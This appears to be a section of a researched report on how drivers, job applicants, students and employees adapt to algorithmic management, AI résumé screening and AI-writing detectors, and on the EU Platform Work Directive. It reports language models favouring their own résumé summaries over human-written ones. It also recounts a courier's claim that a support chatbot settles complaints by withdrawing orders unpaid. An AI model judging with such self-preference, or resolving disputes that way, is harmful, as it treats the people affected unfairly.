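Algorithms can also influence drivers' hours when the rules are public. In *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024) studied a ride-hailing platform that dominated the market in an Asian city of about 11 million people. The platform gave nearby jobs first to drivers with high scores. Drivers earned points for the hours they had worked over the previous thirty days, with extra points for certain hours, mainly around midday and at night. The app showed them the formula, their score and how they compared with other drivers.

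Chen and colleagues analysed records of 40,104 drivers from December 2018. They classed 59 per cent as "committed", meaning that the driver had worked at least two consecutive favoured hours on 8 or more of the month's 21 working days. All drivers faced the same fares, but the committed ones earned about 8 per cent more an hour than the others and spent 10.5 per cent less time waiting. The researchers found that differences in location, cancellations and driving speed could not explain the gap.

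The platform could reward drivers for working the hours when it most needed them by paying them more at other times. According to the researchers' model, the city would have been especially short of drivers at around 1 and 2 p.m. without the scoring rule, but the gap in pay between committed drivers and the rest was large between 5 and 8 a.m. A driver who worked through an unattractive afternoon could get better jobs the next morning, so it made sense to plan the whole month rather than decide hour by hour.

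The data cover one month when the rule was already in force, so they can't show whether drivers changed their schedules in response to it. Chen and colleagues instead used the model to estimate that, without the rule, the share of drivers choosing a committed schedule would fall by 10 to 11 percentage points. Most committed drivers would therefore have kept similar hours anyway. Drivers from outside the city, for example, tended to work long hours with or without the rule.

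Because these drivers could read the rule, they could plan around it. Interviews with them suggested that people who took up full-time driving first had to arrange things like childcare with their families, and then settled into a routine. That is easier when drivers know the rewards for a schedule in advance. But the same rule made irregular hours costly, so drivers gained predictability and lost some of the flexibility that attracts people to gig work.

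### Whether past choices affect later offers

Under the scoring rule, drivers knew which past behaviour counted, but Uber drivers can only suspect that their past choices affect what they are offered. Claude, for example, says that accepting £3 jobs leads to more of them. Binns and colleagues quote a 2024 call with investors in which Uber's chief executive described "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" and their behaviour. This suggests that Uber personalises offers in some way, but not that it pays drivers less because they have accepted low offers before.

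Kala looked for evidence of this in about 1.9 million trips by 647 American drivers between 2021 and 2025. Uber replaced its old rates in some states in March 2022 and in others that September, and kept them in the rest, so Kala could compare drivers on the new system with drivers still on the old one. Binns and colleagues could not make this comparison.

Pay per trip appears to have fallen under the new system, but it is unclear by how much. The estimates in Kala's preliminary draft range from $0.69 to $2.41, for trips that paid $16.22 on average. Drivers who rejected fewer offers seem to have lost more. A driver whose rejection rate was 10 percentage points lower lost about another 11 cents a trip, or $14 a month, but this result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

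Kala interprets the pattern as a sign that Uber's algorithm works out the lowest pay each driver will accept, but it may have a simpler explanation, which is that some drivers turn down low fares. Suppose Uber offers every driver equal numbers of $8 and $12 trips, all of the same length. A driver who accepts everything averages $10 a trip, and one who refuses the $8 trips averages $12. Under the old rates, drivers couldn't choose this way because they didn't see the fare before accepting. Once they could see it, a gap would open between choosy drivers and the rest even if Uber treated them all alike.

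Kala can't rule this out, because the data contain only completed trips, not the offers drivers refused. The rejection rates are averages over each driver's most recent three months, so they may partly be a response to the new pay system. When Kala used estimates of what the rates would have been without that system, the link with pay was no longer statistically clear. A better test would check whether drivers with different histories get different offers for the same job at the same moment.

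Even if Uber personalises pay, the characteristics of the trip seem to matter far more than who is driving. In Kala's data, lasting differences between drivers accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in pay.

A driver deciding how choosy to be must also consider waiting time. In the UK records, drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more jobs than those whose pay fell. This is compatible with Kala's finding, since someone who accepts more offers may earn less per trip but spend less time waiting unpaid. The two studies' findings on overall waiting time differ. Kala found that waiting between trips fell by about 1.6 minutes under the new system, but left out gaps of more than an hour, which would include the longest waits.

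Kala also built a theoretical model of the ratchet effect, in which drivers can earn more by turning down some early offers to hide how little they would accept. Turning down an offer can also benefit other drivers. In 2019, drivers for the American food-delivery company DoorDash started the #DeclineNow campaign, urging drivers to turn down any order paying less than $7. They believed the app would offer a declined order to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. If so, the increase goes to the next driver, and the one who refused earns nothing from that order.

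*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) modelled the campaign on the assumption that the drivers were right about the app. In the model, average earnings across all drivers always rose. When there were fewer drivers than orders, those who took part gained too, because they could soon expect another order. When there were too many drivers, those who stayed out of the campaign could pick up the orders that others had declined, and those who took part could end up worse off. Sigg and colleagues suggest that drivers organise themselves into shifts so that fewer of them compete for orders at once.

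## Applicants and students who write for an automated reader

Job applicants and students get less practice than drivers, who can learn from misjudging one offer because another arrives within minutes. An applicant may be rejected without reasons and never find out whether a person read the application. A student may know only that the teacher uses a detector, software that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Both have reason to write for the software, but sounding like a chatbot may help an applicant and hurt a student.

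### Screening software and AI-written résumés

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing when they screen applications. They took 2,245 résumés that jobseekers had written before chatbots were in wide use, removed the opening summary from each, and had nine models write replacements based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger candidate.

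Six of the nine models strongly preferred their own summary to the human one. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for measurable differences in writing quality, these models chose their own summary in about 83 to 91 per cent of comparisons, which is 67 to 82 percentage points more often than they chose the human one. In an October 2025 conference abstract, Xu and colleagues had reported a maximum gap of 92 points. Two smaller models had a much weaker preference, and the smallest had none.

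A judge could have good reasons to prefer the AI summaries, which may include more useful information. In one example, the human summary describes an analytical, friendly person who wants a job in customer service. GPT-4o's version adds that the applicant has a degree, speaks English and Twi, and has worked as a teacher and nursing aide. The judging models saw only the summaries, not the details left out of them. Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which the models could only polish the human summary, without adding or removing information. The preference weakened, but most of the models still favoured their own wording. The researchers also had 18 people judge some of the pairs, and the three models involved tended to pick their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better.

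Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four finalists from five people's own résumés and an AI-written version of each. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If those percentages are relative increases, the AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two under an unbiased screener. The paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and if it does so here, the advantage was larger.

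Using a capable model may matter more than using the same one as the employer. The models' preference for their own summaries was much smaller and less consistent when the alternative was another AI's, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the letters out of 10. When the judges saw only the letter, the most favoured writer scored an average of 0.45 points above the norm. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. In the worst pairing of tools, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. AI wrote every letter, so the study can't show how applicants who wrote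 their own would have done. Closely matching the job advertisement improved scores the most, and applicants can do that without knowing what software the employer uses.

Employers can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues tried telling the judging model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. They also tried letting two small models with little or no bias outvote it.

| Judging model | Gap in favour of its own summaries | After the instruction | After the vote |
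|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 points | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 | 29 |

The vote worked better, but much of its effect could be arithmetic, since two judges choosing at random would halve the gap, taking GPT-4o from 82 to 41. The real votes reduced the gap further, but Xu and colleagues measured only the bias, so it isn't clear how well such a panel would tell strong applicants from weak ones.

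Applicants can't apply these fixes or check whether an employer has, so someone who expects software to read their résumé first has good reason to let AI rewrite it. The researchers also want rules that make employers disclose when they use AI to screen résumés, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026). Disclosure would tell applicants when rewriting might help, but if employers also named the model, applicants could start using the same one to rewrite their résumés.

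### How the pressure spreads

Suppose ten equally qualified people compete for four interviews, and an AI-written CV always has 1.6 times the chance of a human-written one. If nobody uses AI, everyone has a 40 per cent chance. The first person to use it raises their own chance to 60 per cent. Once all ten use it, everyone's chance is 40 per cent again, but anyone who went back to writing their own CV would have only a 26 per cent chance. People may therefore start using AI to get ahead and continue only to avoid falling behind. The creditworthy applicants in Couto and colleagues' lending model ended up in a similar position, since they all paid to strengthen applications that had been good enough before.

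Employers can also lose out when applicants use AI to write. A carefully tailored application used to be a sign of an able and interested worker, because it took effort to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire freelancers. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that let some paying members generate an application with one click. As Pagan and colleagues summarise the results, widespread AI use made written applications uninformative, and clients hired high-ability workers 19 per cent less often. The clients were choosing freelancers themselves, so AI-written applications can do this harm even when no AI screens them.

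### How many applicants adapt

People who use AI to write an application aren't necessarily writing it for an AI. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which covers 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, found that a meaningful share of workers used the site's AI tool. They may have wanted to save time or improve their English. HRreview's *Most job applications 'ignored'* reports that 54 per cent of jobseekers told the recruitment firm Robert Walters they use AI to support their applications, possibly for the same reasons.

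In a 2026 survey by the job board CV-Library, almost three in ten UK jobseekers said they had drafted their CVs and cover letters for AI, nearly triple the share a year earlier (The Global Recruiter, *Candidates writing for AI, not recruiters*, 2026). They did so because they believed AI might read them (Jones, *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests*, 2026). This is the closest measure of how many applicants try to tailor their applications to a screening system, but it relies on self-reports and doesn't show how much they changed what they wrote.

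Other applicants give up when they meet AI screening bots. *The AI gatekeeper* (FM Business Daily, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of candidates in an earlier CV-Library survey said they abandon applications at that point, and 53 per cent believed an algorithm had rejected them before anyone saw their CV. *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (Salivio, 2026) gives the sample as 1,067 candidates and 424 recruiters and employers. The 53 per cent figure measures suspicion, since rejected applicants can rarely check whether an algorithm made the decision.

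*Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young jobseekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. They have some reason to worry, since *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of employers are wary of candidates who use it. In a survey of nearly 500 recruiters, 81 per cent said AI had made CVs more standardised and less distinctive (FM Business Daily, *AI is standardising CVs and reshaping hiring decisions according to research*, 2026). An applicant may therefore need wording that gets past the software but doesn't look like AI to the recruiter who reads the shortlist.

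### Writing to pass a detector

AI detectors look for statistical patterns in a text because, unlike plagiarism software, they have no copied source to show a teacher. Muhlbauer's *Writing Under Surveillance* describes the two measures that one detector, GPTZero, discloses. Perplexity is how hard it is for a language model to predict each word from the ones before it. Burstiness is how much the sentences vary in rhythm and structure. The detector treats predictable words and uniform sentences as signs of AI.

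Some students who write their own essays try to lower their AI-detection score before a teacher sees the work. Miles Pulvers, a student at Northeastern University in Boston, told a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, in a piece republished by To Vima, that he never uses AI to write essays but runs every one through a detector. If it flags a sentence, he rewrites the sentence and tests the essay again, repeating this as often as necessary.

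Jacobs's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes an essay that a detector rated 18 per cent AI-written. When the student changed "devoid" to "without", the score fell to zero. The article also describes three students of Dadland Maye, who teaches writing. One had always written her own work, but began running drafts through AI tools to see whether a detector would flag them. Another, falsely accused by a teacher in a different class, paid for several AI services and studied how detection works. A third spent hours rephrasing original sentences.

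A student at Hunter College in New York worried that revising a long paper to satisfy a detector would make the writing less mature, according to Muhlbauer. This may well happen, but neither Muhlbauer nor Jacobs compares the quality of essays before and after such changes. Both describe individual students, so they can't show how common defensive rewriting is. The writing-software company Grammarly told the columnist that more than 500,000 people a week, most of them students, use its AI and plagiarism checker. That figure also includes people checking for plagiarism and people disguising AI text.

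### How often detectors are wrong

Goldbach (2026), who used to build plagiarism software, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. The figure comes from a 2023 Stanford study, so the detectors are now several years old. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors flagged fewer than 10 per cent of native speakers' essays, according to *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026). That paper suggests that writers with a limited vocabulary choose more predictable words, which detectors mistake for AI writing.

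More recent evidence shows that the result depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers and on a version of each that a native speaker had edited. The share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from none to all, depending on the detector. The edits raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others, so a student can't count on any one style to pass them all. One 16-year-old in the *Wall Street Journal* column ran his own paper through five detectors, got five different results and stopped using them.

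Muhlbauer cites a calculation that a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 223,500 of the 22.35 million essays that first-year American college students write in a year, if a detector checked every essay. A wrong flag doesn't always lead to an accusation, because a teacher may ignore it or ask the student first. Muhlbauer also reports that Black teenagers are twice as likely as white teenagers to be accused. Outside education, Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say that editors' detectors wrongly flagged their submissions, and who don't know why.

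### Honest writers and people hiding AI text

Students protecting honest work and students hiding AI text may both test a draft in a detector, change whatever it flags and test it again. Leticia Villaseñor, a history teacher in Los Angeles, told the *Wall Street Journal* that students get AI to write their essays and then use detectors to make the writing seem human. An honest student's work should pass without changes, so the hours spent rewriting it are an example of what Milli and colleagues call social burden.

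A teacher can't tell from a finished essay who wrote the first draft, but a record of the writing process may show it. One student cleared himself by showing his teacher the history of his Google document. The University of North Georgia put another student on academic probation, although she said she had used Grammarly only to correct spelling and grammar. Grammarly then created a tool that records which parts of a text the writer typed, pasted or produced with AI.

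AI detectors may be worse at catching people who disguise AI text than people who use AI openly for small corrections. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on academic abstracts. Given a random older abstract and a random AI rewrite, one detector would have rated the rewrite as more likely to be AI 98 per cent of the time. But the detectors caught less than 4 per cent of AI text that had been through a "humaniser", a tool that rewords it to avoid detection. They often flagged abstracts that AI had only refined. The study used a single humaniser and no student essays, so the rates could differ in a classroom.

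If more cheats use humanisers, a flag becomes weaker evidence against a student. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 900. Honest students wrote nine of the 89 flagged essays, or about one in ten. If all 100 cheats then use a humaniser and the detector catches only four, it flags 13 essays, and the same nine make up more than two-thirds of them.

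Honest students might also be tempted to protect themselves with a rewriting tool. This could lower their AI-detection score, but AI would then have written some of their submission, and a record of the writing process would show that.

### Guessing what the judge wants

Applicants who let AI rewrite their CVs are guessing that it will help, and experiments partly support them. There is less evidence for the students' guess that plainer writing is safer. Replacing an unusual word with a common one can make a sentence more predictable, and predictable wording may be why detectors flagged the non-native speakers' essays. Removing "devoid" helped one student with one detector, but simplifying a whole essay could raise its AI-detection score.

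Students can test their guesses about what a detector will flag, which applicants can rarely do with an employer's own screening system. The test is reliable only if the teacher uses the same detector. Claire Krieger, a student at Fordham University in New York, checked a paper with one tool, which flagged only some quotations. Her professor used another, which flagged a sentence she says she wrote herself. She went to see the professor and explained. A rejected applicant seldom has anyone to explain to and may not know that software was involved.

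Neither group's behaviour depends entirely on AI. Long before employers used chatbots to read CVs, applicants tailored them to human recruiters. Muhlbauer also describes an instructor at LaGuardia Community College in New York who suspected a student of using AI because the paper seemed too polished and didn't match how the student spoke. The student denied it and offered to show earlier drafts. The instructor eventually dropped the accusation, but warned the student about using Grammarly and a thesaurus. A student in that class would have had as much reason to write more plainly as one who feared a detector.

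## Surveys of algorithmically managed workers, and what softens the effects

Algorithmic management began on platforms such as Uber but has spread to ordinary employees in banks, warehouses, hospitals and call centres. In large surveys, researchers ask these employees whether software does part of a manager's job and how they feel at work. The surveys cover far more people than interviews with drivers or freelancers can, so they give a better idea of how common the practice is and what tends to accompany it. They provide much less evidence about whether people try to predict the software's decisions or change their behaviour to get better ones.

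### How common it is

The largest survey, AIM-WORK, reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU member states by phone in late 2024 and early 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, designed it to measure how often automatic systems do managers' usual tasks with little or no human input. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, report that such systems allocate shifts or working hours to 24 per cent of employees and tasks to 21 per cent. Thirteen per cent receive automatic points or prizes, 12 per cent appear in automatic rankings and 10 per cent follow automated instructions. Seven per cent could automatically lose shifts if their rating fell too low, and software sets the pace of work for 5 per cent. The figures vary widely by country, with software assigning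 tasks to 40 per cent of workers in Poland but 7 per cent in Greece.

Self-employed people in principle manage themselves, but their figures are only slightly lower, at 20 per cent for working hours and 18 per cent for tasks. Some may have chosen the software to organise their own work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think it plausible that many others depend on a client or platform that controls them much as an employer would.

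Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, asked employees about three practices in its 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. It reported the results in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026). In the United States, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) is based on a nationally representative July 2024 survey of 1,273 workers.

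| What the software does | AIM-WORK (EU) | European Working Conditions Survey (EU) | US survey (some or all of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets shifts or working hours | 24% | 10% | 34% |
| Assigns tasks | 21% | 18% | 32% |
| Monitors performance or productivity | Asked differently | 19% | 37% |

The two European surveys roughly agree about tasks but not about working hours, possibly because they worded the question differently. AIM-WORK asked whether people's shifts were automatically allocated "via a digital device", and an employee who receives a rota on a phone might say yes even if a manager wrote it. Eurofound asked whether a computer program determines working hours, which is a stricter test.

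Employers report much higher figures. In the OECD's survey, 79 per cent of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used algorithmic management. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues point out that the OECD's definition is broader and includes monitoring. A firm also counts as a user even if its software manages only a few of its staff.

Monitoring is even more common among people who find work online. In another Eurofound survey, of almost 4,000 platform workers in 15 member states, about 78 per cent said that a system logged their time, 67 per cent that it monitored their communications, and 53 per cent that it took screenshots or recorded their keystrokes.

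### Stress, autonomy and speed

Across the EU, algorithmic management is only weakly correlated with workers' stress and autonomy. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues distinguish algorithmic direction, in which software allocates work and gives instructions, from algorithmic evaluation, in which it ranks and rewards workers. Direction had a correlation of 0.03 with stress, which accounts for less than a thousandth of the differences in stress between workers. Evaluation had a correlation of −0.01 with stress, and both had a correlation of −0.04 with autonomy.

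An analysis for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, seems to find a much larger association. Among the 27,250 workers surveyed, each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with 21 per cent more psychosocial risks, such as time pressure and poor communication, and 16.5 per cent more health problems.

These results can be reconciled. Suppose software directs 100 of 1,000 workers, and 30 of those 100 report high stress, compared with 225 of the other 900. High stress is a fifth more common among the workers directed by software (30 per cent against 25), but the correlation is only about 0.03, because most stressed workers have no such software and most workers who have it aren't stressed. A practice can therefore noticeably affect the workers subject to it and still explain very little of the stress in Europe.

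Averages can also hide what happens to people who are subject to several practices at once. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that only 2 per cent of EU workers faced four practices together: direction, evaluation, monitoring of their physical location or presence, and monitoring of their activity on computers and phones. These workers scored 0.27 standard deviations below average for autonomy and 0.21 above average for stress, so a typical member of the group was more stressed than about 58 per cent of all workers.

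Another 7 per cent faced both physical monitoring and algorithmic direction, which is typical in transport and industry. They also tended to have more stress and less autonomy than average. Workers who faced algorithmic evaluation on top of these two practices had average stress, so adding a practice doesn't always make things worse. The 9 per cent who faced computer monitoring and algorithmic evaluation, mostly in office jobs, had about average conditions and often better pay.

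Later work on the same survey compares individual practices. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) links algorithmic management overall to lower autonomy, fewer chances to take breaks and more stress. Practices that dictate how people carry out tasks, and how fast, had the clearest links to lost discretion and more intense work. Exposure to several practices tended to reinforce the bad outcomes.

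The link with autonomy is partly a result of how AIM-WORK measures autonomy. Its questions cover whether people can choose the order, method and speed of their work, so anyone whose speed is set by a machine will almost inevitably score lower. The link with stress is more informative, because a person could have a machine set their pace and still feel calm.

Of the three practices that Eurofound's survey compared, performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. The survey did not treat pace-setting as a separate practice, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. Monitoring also seemed to worsen the effects of job strain, meaning demands that exceed the resources a worker has to meet them, such as support and control over the work. Strained employees who were monitored by software reported slightly more exhaustion, slightly more conflict between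 work and family, and slightly less engagement than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict when added together. Automated task allocation made no difference to the effects of strain, and automated scheduling may have softened them slightly.

The US survey comes closest to measuring a change in behaviour, because it asked people whether they worked "faster than is healthy or safe". Hertel-Fernandez compared workers who said their employer never monitored their productivity electronically with those who said their employer monitored it all the time.

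| | Never monitored | Monitored all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Work too fast for health or safety, some or all of the time | 15% | 46% |
| Feel anxious at work, some or all of the time | 41% | 53% |
| Had a work injury in the past year | about 4% | about 9% |

The gap in speed is far larger than the gap in anxiety. Automatic task assignment was associated with a similar difference in speed, 47 per cent against 15. Workers who hurry to meet a target may be trying to satisfy the system, but workers with too much to do would give the same answer. The injury figures are less certain than the others because only 7 per cent of the sample, or about 90 people, had been injured.

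Workers' beliefs about the purpose of monitoring also mattered. Among monitored workers who strongly agreed that their employer used it to discipline staff, 57 per cent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. The gap was wider, 67 per cent against 14, for the belief that the employer used monitoring to discourage people from raising problems. Monitoring that workers thought was meant to protect their health or improve their performance had no link with unsafe speed or injuries. Similarly, in Schlund and Zitek's study of an imagined sales job, algorithmic monitoring seemed less restrictive when its purpose was to help people develop. But the survey results don't show that workers' beliefs made them work too fast, because a harsh manager could make staff both hurry and distrust the monitoring.

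### What the associations leave open

Employers may choose to install this software in jobs that were already stressful. A parcel depot with tight deadlines has more reason than a museum to buy a system that times its staff, and its staff would probably feel more pressure even without one. Night work and low pay can also cause stress on their own. In AIM-WORK, algorithmic management was slightly more common among people who work at night, and workers who faced all four kinds of control earned 0.44 standard deviations less than average.

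After Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for characteristics of the workers and their workplaces, people under constant productivity monitoring were still nearly twice as likely to report an injury (9.6 per cent against 5.2 per cent), and the gap in unsafe speed also remained. This makes it less likely that industry or firm size explains the pattern, but differences that weren't measured still could. Even within one industry, the managers who drive staff hardest may also be the ones who buy the software. An employer might also start monitoring because it already has a bad safety record.

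The same workers also reported both the monitoring and the outcomes compared with it. Hertel-Fernandez notes that workers may not know they are being monitored, or may believe they are when they aren't. If anxious people are more likely to suspect monitoring, reported monitoring will correlate with anxiety whatever the employer does.

Some of these problems could hide harm instead of exaggerating it. Employees who can't bear a system may quit before anyone surveys them. Computer monitoring is also more common in better-paid office jobs, whose advantages could offset any damage it does. In Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025), three of the AIM-WORK researchers mention case studies in which these systems often reduced physical risks to workers but increased psychological ones. Surveying the same people before and after a system arrives would help isolate its effects, as would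 introducing it first at randomly chosen sites.

Even if the software were proven to affect workers, AI might not be the cause, since algorithmic management also includes simple programs. An employee may not know whether AI assigned a shift, and the main survey questions mention only automatic systems or computer programs. The surveys also don't compare people managed by software with people whose human supervisor sets the same pace and checks it as often, who might give much the same answers.

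### A say in how the system works

Similar software may affect workers differently depending on their workplace. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank, and several Nordic think tanks surveyed union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland, with support from Nordic trade unions. Reported sample sizes range from 5,141 to over 6,000. According to FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), 76 per cent of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. These workers reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. Stress was nearly twice as high in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively as in those without it.

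Employees' influence on decisions at work and transparency about management's decisions both appeared to soften these effects. Where both were high, algorithmic management was not associated with lower job satisfaction, less sense of autonomy or less trust between staff and managers. In Norway, the negative effects were much weaker, and sometimes disappeared, where managers were open about their decisions. But the main list of things that influence and transparency protected does not include stress or workload, and Asbjørn Sonne Nørgaard, who co-wrote the study, warned that employees can be under only so much surveillance and control without harm.

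Transparency in this study concerns how managers make decisions, which is broader than seeing how an algorithm works. Influence goes further than transparency because it may let employees get a target changed.

Managers who listen to staff may also hire enough people, forgive a bad day or use the software more gently, and any of these could explain why their employees feel better. The survey can't separate the effect of being consulted from that of having a considerate employer. Consulting people is also easier in some workplaces than in others. In the Finnish part of the study, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about the algorithms or felt able to influence decisions about their use.

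Unions are one way for workers to gain influence. In the US survey, about 85 per cent of unionised workers reported being monitored, compared with 64 per cent of other workers. But 65 per cent of unionised workers thought the technology was there to protect health and safety, compared with 37 per cent of the rest. Hertel-Fernandez suggests that collective bargaining sets standards for how employers use it. If so, the amount of monitoring may matter less than the rules on what employers can do with the results. The difference may also arise because unions are common in industries where safety equipment is useful anyway.

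National differences in Europe fit the idea that labour institutions protect workers. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), also based on AIM-WORK, found that algorithmic management was linked to lower autonomy and more intense work almost only in central and eastern member states. In western ones, its effect on job quality was generally neutral. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions.

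Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues note that Germany has a lot of manufacturing but little of the combination of physical monitoring and algorithmic direction typical of the sector. This weakens the alternative explanation that eastern Europe has more factory work, but it doesn't prove that institutions are responsible. Wages, the age of the machinery and how easily workers can find another job also differ between countries, and the last of these affects how much workers depend on their employer.

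### Explanations that help, and too many of them

Freelancers ranked by a secret formula wanted to know what they had done wrong. An experiment with more than 1,100 gig workers tested whether explaining an algorithm's decisions helps. Macquarie University's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers* describes two kinds of explanation. A local explanation gives details of the case, such as how late a delivery was. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if the worker had acted differently, for example by taking another route.

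Either kind of explanation could help on its own, but the two together overloaded people, who became less willing to accept the decision and trusted the platform less. The researchers concluded that acceptance depends on whether workers can easily take in an explanation, and that acceptance in turn shapes their trust and sense of fairness. Miles Yang, one of the researchers, told the Australian technology publication Information Age that counterfactual explanations are "super effective" when they are simple.

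Counterfactual explanations describe the behaviour that would have brought a better result, so they are especially relevant to whether people learn to do what a system rewards. A courier who reads that a different route would have avoided a penalty can plan the next delivery accordingly and has less need for a folk theory. The same information could also help someone game the system.

The overload may depend partly on timing. Yang gave the example of a delivery rider weaving through traffic, who has no use for a detailed log. A courier at home trying to overturn a suspension might want the full record. A platform could meet both needs by giving a short explanation immediately and the full data on request.

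Workers may also accept a decision without good reason. A clear and friendly explanation, for example, could persuade them to put up with a mistaken penalty. If platforms judged explanations only by how many workers stopped complaining, they might write soothing messages instead of correcting errors.

Complaining can be discouraging for workers. Alexi Edwards, a food courier and union delegate in Australia, told Information Age that he often had to get past a "hostile AI gatekeeper" to reach a human at the delivery company DoorDash. He said the support chatbot tries to settle a problem by taking the order away from the courier, without paying them but without lowering their completion rate. A courier worried about that rate has a reason to accept, even if they deserved the pay. This is one courier's account, and DoorDash did not respond to the publication before its deadline.

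Australia also has an example of accountability in Bovens's sense. Since 2024, drivers and couriers there have been able to challenge an unfair removal from a platform before the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. When Uber couldn't justify removing one driver, the commission ordered it to pay the driver's lost wages.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, mostly as freelancers with no right to sick leave, paid holidays or a minimum wage. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, tries to give them both information and a way to object. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write these protections into national law.

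Haász (2026) explains in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that the directive requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions, and bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can have a human review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Their representatives gain rights to information and consultation, which could provide some of the influence that mattered in the Nordic survey.

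Information makes the system less opaque, and might let a driver work out why an airport trip paid £20 less than last week. Human review is meant to provide accountability, but it would add nothing if the reviewer sent Vladimir the same stock reply he already gets from Uber. The directive would not help him anyway, because the UK is no longer in the EU.

The directive also makes it easier for workers who are freelancers only on paper to claim employee status. If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), an essay on the delays in adopting the directive. This could change workers' behaviour even if the algorithm stayed the same. A courier with a guaranteed minimum wage and sick pay depends less on each order, and so has less reason to guess which behaviour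 the app rewards and adopt it.

Haász reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, adds that unions fear some of the remaining countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

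Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that France was still drafting its legislation the day before the deadline, and they warn that late countries risk fines. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber that represents the states, was still asking the government for a draft bill that autumn. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that it also suggested food-delivery platforms be required to employ their riders directly, which would end the use of subcontractors. Bronowicka and Kocher support the idea. A rider who works for a subcontractor but takes orders from a platform's app may struggle to find out which of them is responsible for a decision.

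The directive's rules on algorithms protect people who work through platforms, so they leave out most of the employees in the European surveys. A warehouse worker with a conventional contract has to rely on other laws. Eurofound lists EU rules on data protection, workplace safety and employee consultation, as well as the AI Act, which classes certain AI systems for managing workers as high-risk.

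Platform workers in different member states will gain the new rights at different times, which could at least help researchers study the effects. If couriers in Italy began to refuse more bad orders or contest more penalties after the law changed, while couriers for the same company in a country without the law did not, the rights would be a likely cause. Kala used the staggered introduction of Uber's new pay system in American states in the same way.

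## Employees who report to an AI manager

Employees who get their shifts or tasks from software usually have a human boss as well. In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened two small businesses where an AI agent does most of the boss's job. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email and a company card. Luna manages Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Only a handful of people work for them, but these employees communicate with their boss in ordinary language, can argue with it, and have told reporters what they think of it.

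### What the agents control

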